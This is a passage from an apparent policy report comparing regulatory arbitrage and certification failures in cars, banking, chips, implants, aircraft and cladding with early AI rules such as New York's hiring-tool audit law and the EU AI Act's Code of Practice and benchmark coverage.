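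A separate change had a much larger effect in model year 2011, when NHTSA began counting small two-wheel-drive SUVs as cars. This moved nearly 1.1 million vehicles, or 9.4% of that year's sales, out of the truck category, according to the Department of Energy. The agency has now amended the classification again. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which its administrator signed in September, attributes design decisions that matched neither market demand nor families' needs to earlier "regulatory distortions". But the category may matter less from now on because the new standards carry no penalties, according to Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions*.

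### Ford's disposable seats

Ford had the opposite incentive at the border, where it wanted its vans to count as passenger vehicles. The United States charges a 25% duty on imported cargo vans and 2.5% on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". On a hypothetical van declared at $20,000, the difference is $4,500.

From 2009 Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey. Customers had ordered them as two-seat cargo vans, but every one arrived with a second row of seats. According to the appeal court's ruling in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (Wallach, 2019), a digit in each van's identification number marked it for stripping. After the van cleared customs, but before it left the port, workers unbolted the rear seats and their belts, fixed a steel panel over the footwell and laid a cargo mat. The seats were scrapped or recycled. Because no passenger would use them,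 Ford had gradually made them cheaper by removing the headrests, the folding mechanism, some of the wires that support a passenger's back and the black paint on the frame.

Customs began to investigate in 2012 and demanded the full 25% in January 2013. Ford sued, and in 2017 the Court of International Trade ruled in its favour. Under a long-standing rule, customs officers classify goods by their condition on arrival, and these vans arrived with seats, seat belts and child locks. The court considered it irrelevant what Ford did afterwards and called the practice legitimate "tariff engineering", which means designing a product to qualify for a lower duty.

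The appeal court reversed that decision in June 2019. Wallach accepted that the vans' structure favoured Ford, since they shared a chassis with the Focus, a passenger car. But he read "principally designed for" as referring to a vehicle's intended use, so the court could consider why Ford had made its design choices and how it sold the vans. The court called the rear seats a "sham" and found that the bare seats, the exposed metal floor and brochures promoting the cargo space all indicated that the vans were meant to carry goods.

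The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020. In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million, made up of about $183.5 million in lost duties and over $181 million in penalties, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024). The Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* says that the settlement covered claims that Ford had understated the value of some vans, as well as the claims about the seats, and that no one had determined liability. Ford told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with much of the government's account (*Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case*, 2024).

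A court accepted Ford's manoeuvre as lawful avoidance, but a higher court later decided that the vans had been in the wrong category all along. On the higher court's reading, the manoeuvre was a breach that customs had missed for about three years before investigating. The customs-law blog post *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019) stresses that the ruling didn't outlaw tariff engineering in general.

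Chrysler and Ford both relied on a removable rear seat, but only Ford lost, partly because its customers never saw the seats, while Chrysler's customers received theirs and could use them. The wording of the rules also mattered. The fuel-economy rule depended on what a vehicle's design would permit, which anyone can check by removing the seat, while the tariff depended on what the vehicle was for. A provider that relies on a carefully worded "intended purpose" under the AI Act is closer to Ford's position, because an authority can compare the wording with the sales material.

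### Bank guarantees that needed little capital

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. Under the international rules in force before the 2008 crisis, the basic requirement was 8% of a bank's assets after weighting them for risk. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%.

A bank could lower its capital requirement by moving loans into a conduit, a separate company it set up for the purpose. The conduit paid for the loans by selling commercial paper, debt that falls due within weeks or months, and repaid it by selling more. Investors bought the paper because the bank guaranteed it.

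If the bank promised to cover losses on the loans, the capital rules required it to hold as much capital as if it had kept them. But regulators treated a "liquidity guarantee" as a minor commitment if it lasted no more than a year and promised only to provide cash when the conduit couldn't sell new paper. US banks at first needed no capital for such a guarantee, and from 2004 they had to hold capital against 10% of the amount.

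For $1 billion of company loans, the sums are as follows:

| Arrangement | Amount that counts | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps the loans | $1 billion | $80 million |
| Conduit, with a full credit guarantee | $1 billion | $80 million |
| Conduit, with a liquidity guarantee (US, from 2004) | $100 million | $8 million |

The third arrangement cut the requirement by 90%, but the bank kept nearly all the risk. A liquidity guarantee typically excluded loans that had already defaulted, but this protected the bank very little because loans usually take longer to default than commercial paper takes to fall due. Nervous investors could decline to buy new paper, and the bank then had to pay them off and take on the loans, which had not yet defaulted. If the loans later lost 5% of their value, the bank would lose $50 million on assets for which it had set aside $8 million.

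By August 2007, when investors became nervous, banks had put about $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without Risk Transfer*, found that banks bore most of the losses and outside investors bore few.

Acharya and colleagues found that banks with less capital made more use of the guarantees that saved capital, as one would expect if the rule was driving the decision. Banks might have had other reasons to use conduits, such as cheap short-term funding, but they largely stayed out of the business in Spain and Portugal, where regulators demanded the same capital whether the assets were in a conduit or on the bank's own books.

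US regulators ended the special treatment in 2010. By then, they had learned from the crisis where the risk was, and accountants had changed their own rules so that many conduits went back on the banks' balance sheets. In the example, the requirement would return to $80 million.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, to slow the country's military use of AI. The main rule applied only to chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, which the bureau calculates by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers link thousands of chips to train a large model.

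Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a Chinese version of its stronger H100, and cut the data rate from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

The slower link was a handicap, but engineers could work around much of it. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, then one of the strongest openly available models, on 2,048 H800s. It described how it arranged the computation so that the chips spent less time waiting for one another.

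The bureau closed this route in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange limit, so 4,800 points of processing power were enough to require a licence. To stop firms from selling many small chips in place of a large one, it added a measure of "performance density", which is processing power divided by chip area. Weaker data-centre chips also came under control if they reached 2,400 points with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 points with a density of at least 3.2.

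Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had 2,368 points and a density of about 2.9, just under both of the lower limits. It had only about 15% of the H100's processing power. But the rule didn't count memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the standard H100, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. Memory speed matters more for running a model than for training one, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each word it produces. The H20 was therefore good for serving customers, despite being poor for training.

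Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that she would control any chip redesigned around a threshold "the very next day". The government did not require a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip until April 2025, under a new administration. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect.

The government then reversed course, agreeing in the summer of 2025 to license H20 sales. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, and the bureau wrote this into its rules in January 2026. Exporters still needed a licence, but officials would consider applications case by case for chips with fewer than 21,000 points and less than 6.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, subject to conditions such as volume limits. The H200 has nearly 16,000 points, more than three times the 2022 limit. The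 bureau now counted memory bandwidth, but the new rule allowed more exports than the one Nvidia had designed around.

None of these redesigns broke the rules. The government set a threshold and Nvidia sold chips below it, which the threshold was partly meant to allow. Whether this defeated the controls depends on how dangerous an H20 is in China, and successive administrations have disagreed about that.

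### What made the changes cheap, and what restrains them

In each case the rule used something easy to check in place of the thing that regulators cared about, and the firm could change the first without changing the second very much:

| Product | What the rule checked | What the firm changed | Time until the regulator responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT Cruiser | Flat floor after removing the seats | Floor and seat fittings | Six years to a new rule, which became binding about five years later |
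| Ford vans | Design for carrying people | Temporary rear seats | Three years to an investigation, ten to the appeal ruling |
| Bank conduits | Type and length of guarantee | Contract terms | About six years after the 2004 US rule |
| A800 and H800 | Data exchange between chips | Speed of the links | Under a year for the A800 |
| H20 | Processing power and density | Less processing power, faster memory | Over a year |

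The chip regulators were the quickest to respond, perhaps because they could amend their own rules and saw each redesign announced in public. But AI chips stay useful for several years, and a rule that stops new sales doesn't recover chips already delivered. A similar problem would arise with the AI Act's compute threshold, since updating it can't undo a model's release.

In *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), the American tax scholar Victor Fleischer describes arbitrage as exploiting the gap between a deal's economic substance and its legal treatment, which never fully closes because legal categories can't follow economic reality exactly. He argues that firms don't use arbitrage everywhere mostly because of the cost of moving a deal from one legal category to another.

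Some of these costs come from the law, because courts can disregard a form whose only purpose is to win better treatment, as Ford discovered. Its penalties roughly doubled the bill for the lost duties. Others are ordinary transaction costs, since restructuring a deal or a product takes money and usually makes it somewhat worse. Banks paid very little to redraft a guarantee, but Nvidia had to sell a chip with most of its processing power missing to Chinese customers who would gladly have bought the full version. Fleischer adds professional, ethical and political restraints: a lawyer may refuse to sign an opinion, managers may find a scheme distasteful, and a firm that embarrasses a government may get a harsher rule. These restraints are harder to observe. CBS News publicized the PT Cruiser's truck status nationally when the car was new, but Chrysler still planned to have the Magnum classified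 as a truck.

A large firm can bear these costs more easily because it can spread the price of a legal opinion or redesign over hundreds of thousands of vans. A small company in the same market may have to follow the rule as intended.

These cases can't show how often arbitrage happens or works. They are well known because somebody noticed the manoeuvre and thought it worth contesting. Schemes that a firm's lawyers rejected leave no public trace, and neither do schemes that succeeded unnoticed. The lags in the table have the same bias, since they include only manoeuvres that a regulator eventually responded to.

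Not every redesign did harm. Ford's seats cost the Treasury money but made nobody less safe, and the PT Cruiser was more practical with removable seats and a flat floor than without them. Only the bank case has good evidence that the hidden risk materialised on a large scale, and its product had changed the least.

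## Certified products that went on to cause harm

Diesel cars, breast implants, an airliner and the cladding on a London tower block all went through some form of certification before they harmed people. Courts, legislators and a public inquiry later obtained the makers' internal documents, which undercover investigators rarely see. The documents show fairly clearly which check failed and who knew about the danger beforehand.

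### Volkswagen's diesels

A carmaker needs an EPA certificate to sell a new model in the United States. In the main emissions test, the car stands on rollers indoors while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds and instruments measure the exhaust. The limit for Volkswagen's diesels was about 0.043 grams per kilometre of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), the ICCT wanted to use cars sold in America to show European legislators that diesels could run cleanly. It wasn't looking for fraud. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) valued the contract at about $69,000.

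The researchers put a portable analyser in each car and drove five routes in California. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its own laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these figures for nitrogen oxides:

| Car | Certification test in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
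| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested there | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

Hills and hard acceleration hardly explain a factor of 15 on ordinary routes, though they make any engine work harder and may well raise a car's emissions above laboratory levels. Car C mostly stayed within the limit on the same roads. The report didn't name the manufacturers, and it warned against generalising from three cars. The university identified cars A and B as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

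Volkswagen announced a recall in December 2014, but it didn't fix the cars' excess emissions. On 3 September 2015, its engineers admitted to California's regulator that the cars contained a "defeat device", illegal software that turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. The EPA issued a notice of violation two weeks later. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the standard. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, it admitted that supervisors in its engine department had known about the deception for years.

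The laboratory test was the step that failed. Regulators fix the speeds and conditions of a test so that they can compare cars fairly and repeat a disputed result. But a manufacturer that knows them can make a car that runs clean only under those conditions. More tests of the same kind would only have produced more passes. The EPA and manufacturers each checked some cars after sale, but these checks had not indicated a problem with the Volkswagens. The university's researchers found the problem because they drove the cars in conditions that the official test didn't cover.

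Estimates of the deaths caused by Volkswagen's excess emissions come from air pollution models, because individual deaths can't be traced to the cars. Steven Barrett and colleagues, at MIT and Harvard, estimated in 2015 that these emissions would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States by the end of that year. Excess diesel emissions were a far larger problem globally and involved many other manufacturers. *Inadequate Diesel Vehicle Testing Results in 38,000 Global Fatalities Annually* (Dawid, 2017) describes a study that attributed 38,000 deaths a year to emissions above the certified limits from diesel cars, lorries and buses. The study cited weak tests as well as cheating as causes.

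A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it might test their vehicles further to look for defeat devices. The European Union began requiring on-road tests in 2017. The scandal was only part of the reason, because a European working group was already preparing the tests when ICCT (2014) published its measurements of 15 diesel cars.

### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required a notified body to examine the implants' design and audit the company's quality system before PIP could put the CE mark on them. PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The design file described a medical-grade gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone.

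The audits covered the company's production procedures, its records of quality checks and whether staff followed the documented system. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, they assessed a process rather than testing the product. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff cleared away the unapproved silicone before the auditors came.

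Doctors eventually noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. French inspectors went to the factory in March 2010, found the industrial silicone and stopped sales. By then, several hundred thousand women had received PIP implants. A British expert group led by Bruce Keogh, medical director of the National Health Service, concluded in 2012 that the implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands. The group found no evidence that the gel caused cancer or other long-term illness, but thousands of women had further surgery to remove the implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

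PIP had gone bankrupt, so some of the women sued the certifier. One was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received her implants in 2008 and claimed €40,000 from TÜV, according to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown TÜV that PIP was using the wrong silicone. The German courts asked the EU court what the law had required of TÜV.

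The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect the manufacturer's business records. The body had to take all necessary steps only if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements. As Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the court confirmed that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later.

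A certifier that never enters the stockroom or reads an invoice is unlikely to find the evidence that, under the ruling, would oblige it to look harder. TÜV could have made surprise visits under the old directive, but it had little commercial reason to annoy a paying client with checks that the law didn't require.

French courts took longer to decide, and the outcome was less favourable to TÜV. A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent. TÜV has maintained throughout that it was a victim of the fraud and that its job did not include testing implants.

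Without waiting for the courts, the European Commission recommended in September 2013 that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. It also advised them to compare the amount of approved raw material a company bought with the number of products it made, a check that could have exposed PIP. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation made unannounced audits compulsory, but set the minimum at one every five years. It requires auditors to test a sample of devices or of the production process. It also requires stronger clinical evidence than the earlier rules, which the reporters with the fake hip and the fruit-net mesh had exploited. The regulation has applied since May 2021, but transitional rules let many older devices stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028.

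Annex VII of the AI Act doesn't mention surprise visits, and they might achieve less with software. An engineer can delete a test report after the auditor arrives, in far less time than a factory needs to move drums of silicone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration approved the 737 MAX as a new version of a design it had first certified in 1967. The aircraft's larger engines affected its handling, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

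The FAA lets some Boeing employees check compliance on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to the company, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which sharply criticizes Boeing and the FAA, but other investigators have largely corroborated the internal documents and interviews it draws on.

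Much of the certification depended on how dangerous an MCAS malfunction would be. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise it as a familiar fault, in which the motor that trims the tail runs out of control, and respond within four seconds. The FAA made the same assumption about that fault in its guidance. A malfunction seemed manageable if pilots reacted that fast, so in its hazard assessment Boeing didn't rate MCAS as dangerous enough to need a second sensor. The software therefore relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

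Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". The company recorded the finding in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018 but never gave it to the FAA. No rule specifically required it to do so. One slow response doesn't show how a typical pilot would react, and the same document listed four seconds as the typical reaction time. But the assessment also left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, and the pilots on both flights that crashed faced several warnings at once.

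MCAS could originally move the horizontal stabiliser, the movable surface at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds. On the same day, the company asked an FAA official to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing told the committee that it had informed regulators many times. Both accounts may be true, since the FAA's offices communicated badly with one another. An international panel of aviation regulators found that Boeing hadn't updated some of the certification documents.

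The FAA at first kept the right to review MCAS itself but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal (2020). FAA certification engineers examined the system in detail only after the first crash. An FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might crash 15 more times over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before it was ready.

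The Transportation Department's independent inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It blamed the guidance, poor communication and the limited independence of the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA in its summary, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. A draft FAA review after the first crash also found gaps in what Boeing had disclosed, but no "noncompliances". The House committee argued that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the rules needed repair.

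Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors. HSToday reports that the FAA kept the compliance decisions for itself when it recertified the aircraft in November 2020. The next month, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 are still listed as open, including one to update the rule that determines which modern requirements apply to a changed version of an old aircraft.

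### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the building with combustible foam insulation and panels of thin aluminium sheets around a polyethylene core. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, led by a retired judge, found in 2019 that the panels were the main reason the flames had spread so fast. Its final report, in September 2024, explained how manufacturers had obtained test results and certificates for such products and presented them to customers.

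Builders could rivet Arconic's panels flat to the wall or fold them into "cassettes" that hung from rails. From 2005 Arconic had test results showing that the cassettes burned far more dangerously than the riveted panels, but it didn't give them to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier that the building trade relied on. The BBA's 2008 certificate was based on the riveted panels' results but covered both forms, including the cassettes used on Grenfell Tower.

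The certificate also stated that the panels could count as Class 0, a British rating based largely on how flames spread across a material's surface. Government guidance accepted this rating for the outside of tall buildings. The rating was a poor measure of the fire risk from a panel whose metal face protected a flammable core only until the heat broke through. The government had reason to know this, because panels with the same kind of core had burned violently in a large test it commissioned in 2001. It did not publish the result or tighten the guidance.

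Celotex supplied most of the insulation. The relevant test sets fire to a full-size section of wall containing the product, and Celotex's first attempt failed in early 2014. For the second, it placed fire-resistant boards at critical points, and the wall passed. The Building Research Establishment, the private laboratory that ran the test, issued a report that didn't mention the boards, and the Inquiry found that the laboratory had been complicit. Celotex then marketed the insulation as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall, although a pass applies only to the exact wall tested.

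A third manufacturer, Kingspan, supplied a small amount of the insulation. For years it had advertised one successful wall test from 2005, even after it changed the product and later tests went badly.

The Inquiry accused all three companies of dishonesty, but it also blamed the organisations that should have caught them. It found the BBA incompetent and too eager to accommodate the manufacturers who paid it. The body that accredited certifiers hadn't examined them rigorously enough, and the local council's building inspectors had approved the refurbishment without properly checking the cladding. Arconic's French subsidiary denied that it had sold an unsafe product or misled any certifier. The Inquiry had no power to decide criminal or civil liability.

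England banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new tall blocks of flats in 2018. The Inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator issue product certificates, attach every test result that supports them, and receive each product's full testing history from its manufacturer. In 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but refused to let it certify products, because it thought this would create a new conflict of interest.

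Requiring a full testing history is the most useful of these ideas for AI. It resembles the AI Act's requirement for "all test reports". A manufacturer can still conceal a test, but under a clear duty to submit every result, it could not defend the omission by saying it had chosen only the most relevant ones.

### Which kind of failure each case was

Three of the four cases were mainly missed breaches, and the 737 MAX comes closest to a lawful gap:

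| Case | Main outcome | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen in the US | Missed breach | Other diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the test, not always illegally |
| PIP | Missed breach | The certifier had no general duty to make the checks that would have exposed the fraud |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Lawful gap | Boeing withheld information, and some requirements didn't apply to an updated old design |
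| Grenfell Tower | Missed breach | Government guidance appeared to accept the panels |

The classification of the MAX as compliant but unsafe is open to challenge. FAA guidance states that no single failure should lead to catastrophe, and a single faulty sensor set off the chain of events on both flights. A critic could say that the aircraft never met the standard and that a mistaken hazard rating hid this. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided on pilot training. Still, the inspector general's finding that everyone followed the process is hard to dismiss. Boeing's own judgement of a hazard determined how strict the requirements were, much as a provider under Article 9 of the AI Act judges which risks are acceptable.

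Grenfell is also a mixed case because the Inquiry concluded in 2019 that the refurbished walls broke the building regulations, which required them to resist the spread of fire adequately. But a builder who read only the official guidance on how to comply could have believed that a Class 0 panel was enough. The guidance seemed to allow a danger that the law prohibited, and a vague harmonised standard could create the same problem for AI.

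The rules covered all four products, but parts of two cases fell outside them. The FAA let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system that new designs must have, because adding it to the 737 would have been expensive and impractical. The House committee thought the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion. In Europe, the emissions limits applied only to a laboratory test until 2017, so a diesel's emissions on the road were largely outside the rules unless the manufacturer had used a defeat device.

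Case histories can't show how often certified products are unsafe. Investigators studied these four because people had died, fallen ill or discovered a fraud, and nobody spent years examining the products that passed the same checks and worked. Four disasters among a thousand certified products would mean a much higher failure rate than four among a million. As with regulatory arbitrage, the cases that nobody noticed are also missing. Volkswagen's fraud might have stayed hidden for much longer if the ICCT had chosen three other cars to test.

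Estimating a failure rate requires tests of many products, including ones nobody suspects. Something close to this exists for European diesel cars, but for few other products. The ICCT later reviewed road and laboratory tests of cars sold before the on-road rules took effect, including 1,400 tests by government authorities. It found "suspicious" levels of nitrogen oxides, which it took as a sign of a likely defeat device, in 77% to 100% of results, depending on the group of cars and the type of test. The ICCT set the threshold for suspicion itself, and carmakers have argued that the law let them reduce emissions controls to protect the engine. But even a much lower figure would mean failure was common in that market, whereas certified airliners very rarely crash because of their design.

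## What happened when AI rules came into force

Rules written specifically for AI have a much shorter record than those for diesel cars and airliners, where test results and accident reports go back decades. One of the longest records for an AI rule comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since July 2023.

### Hiring tools in New York

The law covers any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

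The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each sex and ethnic group. If the tool sends 40% of men and 30% of women through to the next round, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though rejected candidates might still sue under anti-discrimination laws. The city accepted this lawful gap in the hope that publicity would pressure employers.

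*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may exclude some past data, such as data from a particular period, as long as this is disclosed in the published results.

The employer decides whether any of these duties apply. A tool counts only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight can conclude that it doesn't need to arrange an audit or give notice, and it doesn't have to report that conclusion to anyone. A provider that uses the AI Act's Article 6(3) to avoid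 the high-risk category must at least write down its reasons and register the system.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices.

Employers without a notice may be breaking the law, but they may also have a legitimate reason for not posting one. They might use no such software, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the software they use. They might also have told candidates by e-mail, which the rules allow and a student visiting the website wouldn't see. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", because finding nothing is evidence of neither compliance nor breach.

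The compliance rate depends on how many employers used a tool that the law covered, which nobody knew. If 10% of the 391 employers used one, about 39 needed an audit, and the 18 published reports would put compliance at 46%. If 60% used one, about 235 needed an audit, and compliance would be below 8%.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results could also have decided that their tools were out of scope, or stopped using them. Wright and colleagues think this discretion may explain the good scores. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

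A regulator can find out more than a student can, because it can ask an employer which software it uses and how. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, who audits public bodies, examined how well New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did this between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had found one breach. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed. Differences in strictness can hardly explain such a large gap, though some of the 17 might turn out not to be breaches.

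The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected about three-quarters of the calls. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants were often unaware that AI had screened them, and the department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers disclosed nothing. Even a good helpline would therefore probably have received few complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective".

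The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. The city has also passed a law, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), that orders a study of how these tools affect employees. The study doesn't change who decides whether Local Law 144 applies. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers at Nelson Mullins, still listed the audit among three developments in workplace AI rules that employers should know about.

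### Which parts of the AI Act anyone can observe

Nobody can yet repeat the students' exercise on the AI Act's high-risk rules, because none of them applies before December 2027. Researchers could record how accurate CV-sorting products are now and compare the figures later, but a bad product on sale today doesn't show whether the assessment would have stopped it.

The bans, most transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models do apply. The Commission took its first enforcement step under the general-purpose rules. Enforcing those rules can show whether a regulator manages to get information from a reluctant company, but not how often internal control passes an unsafe product, because general-purpose models don't go through a conformity assessment.

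Tech Policy Press points out that the rules for these models applied for a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone, so the lack of penalties that year isn't evidence that companies complied.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns the Act's general duties into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those with systemic risk. Fortune (2026) quotes the Commission's list of such risks, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a model.

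A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework for managing these risks. For each model, it identifies the risks, tests for them, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reports this to the AI Office before releasing the model, then monitors the model in use and reports serious incidents. It must also put named people in charge. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

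Under the Code, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to justify them. This makes the Code more like ISO/IEC 42001 than a laboratory test with a pass mark. But a regulator receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it, whereas an ISO certifier works for the company it audits.

The Code also calls for independent outsiders to evaluate these models in most cases. The AI Office is still working out who is suitable. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

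### Benchmarks and the risks in the Code

AI companies usually support their claims about a model with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues counted how many benchmark questions tested for the capabilities and tendencies that companies should consider under the Code.

They took six benchmarks with a total of 194,955 questions. Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand, and the researchers compared three language models with the experts. They then had the best of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the whole set. A question could receive more than one label. These are some of the counts:

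| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods as fact ("hallucination") | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The large numbers are less impressive than they look. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and they count as hallucination questions only because a wrong answer is a kind of falsehood. The 115,700 questions attributed to MMLU appear to include nearly 100,000 practice questions, since the actual test has about 14,000.

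The zeros depend partly on which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. Their industry survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio, a biosecurity test, but the researchers left it out of the six. They also excluded coding tests, some of which are relevant to whether a model could do AI research. They acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations too. Their finding therefore covers the general benchmarks that companies most often publicise. A company that offered only those scores would have no evidence about loss of control.

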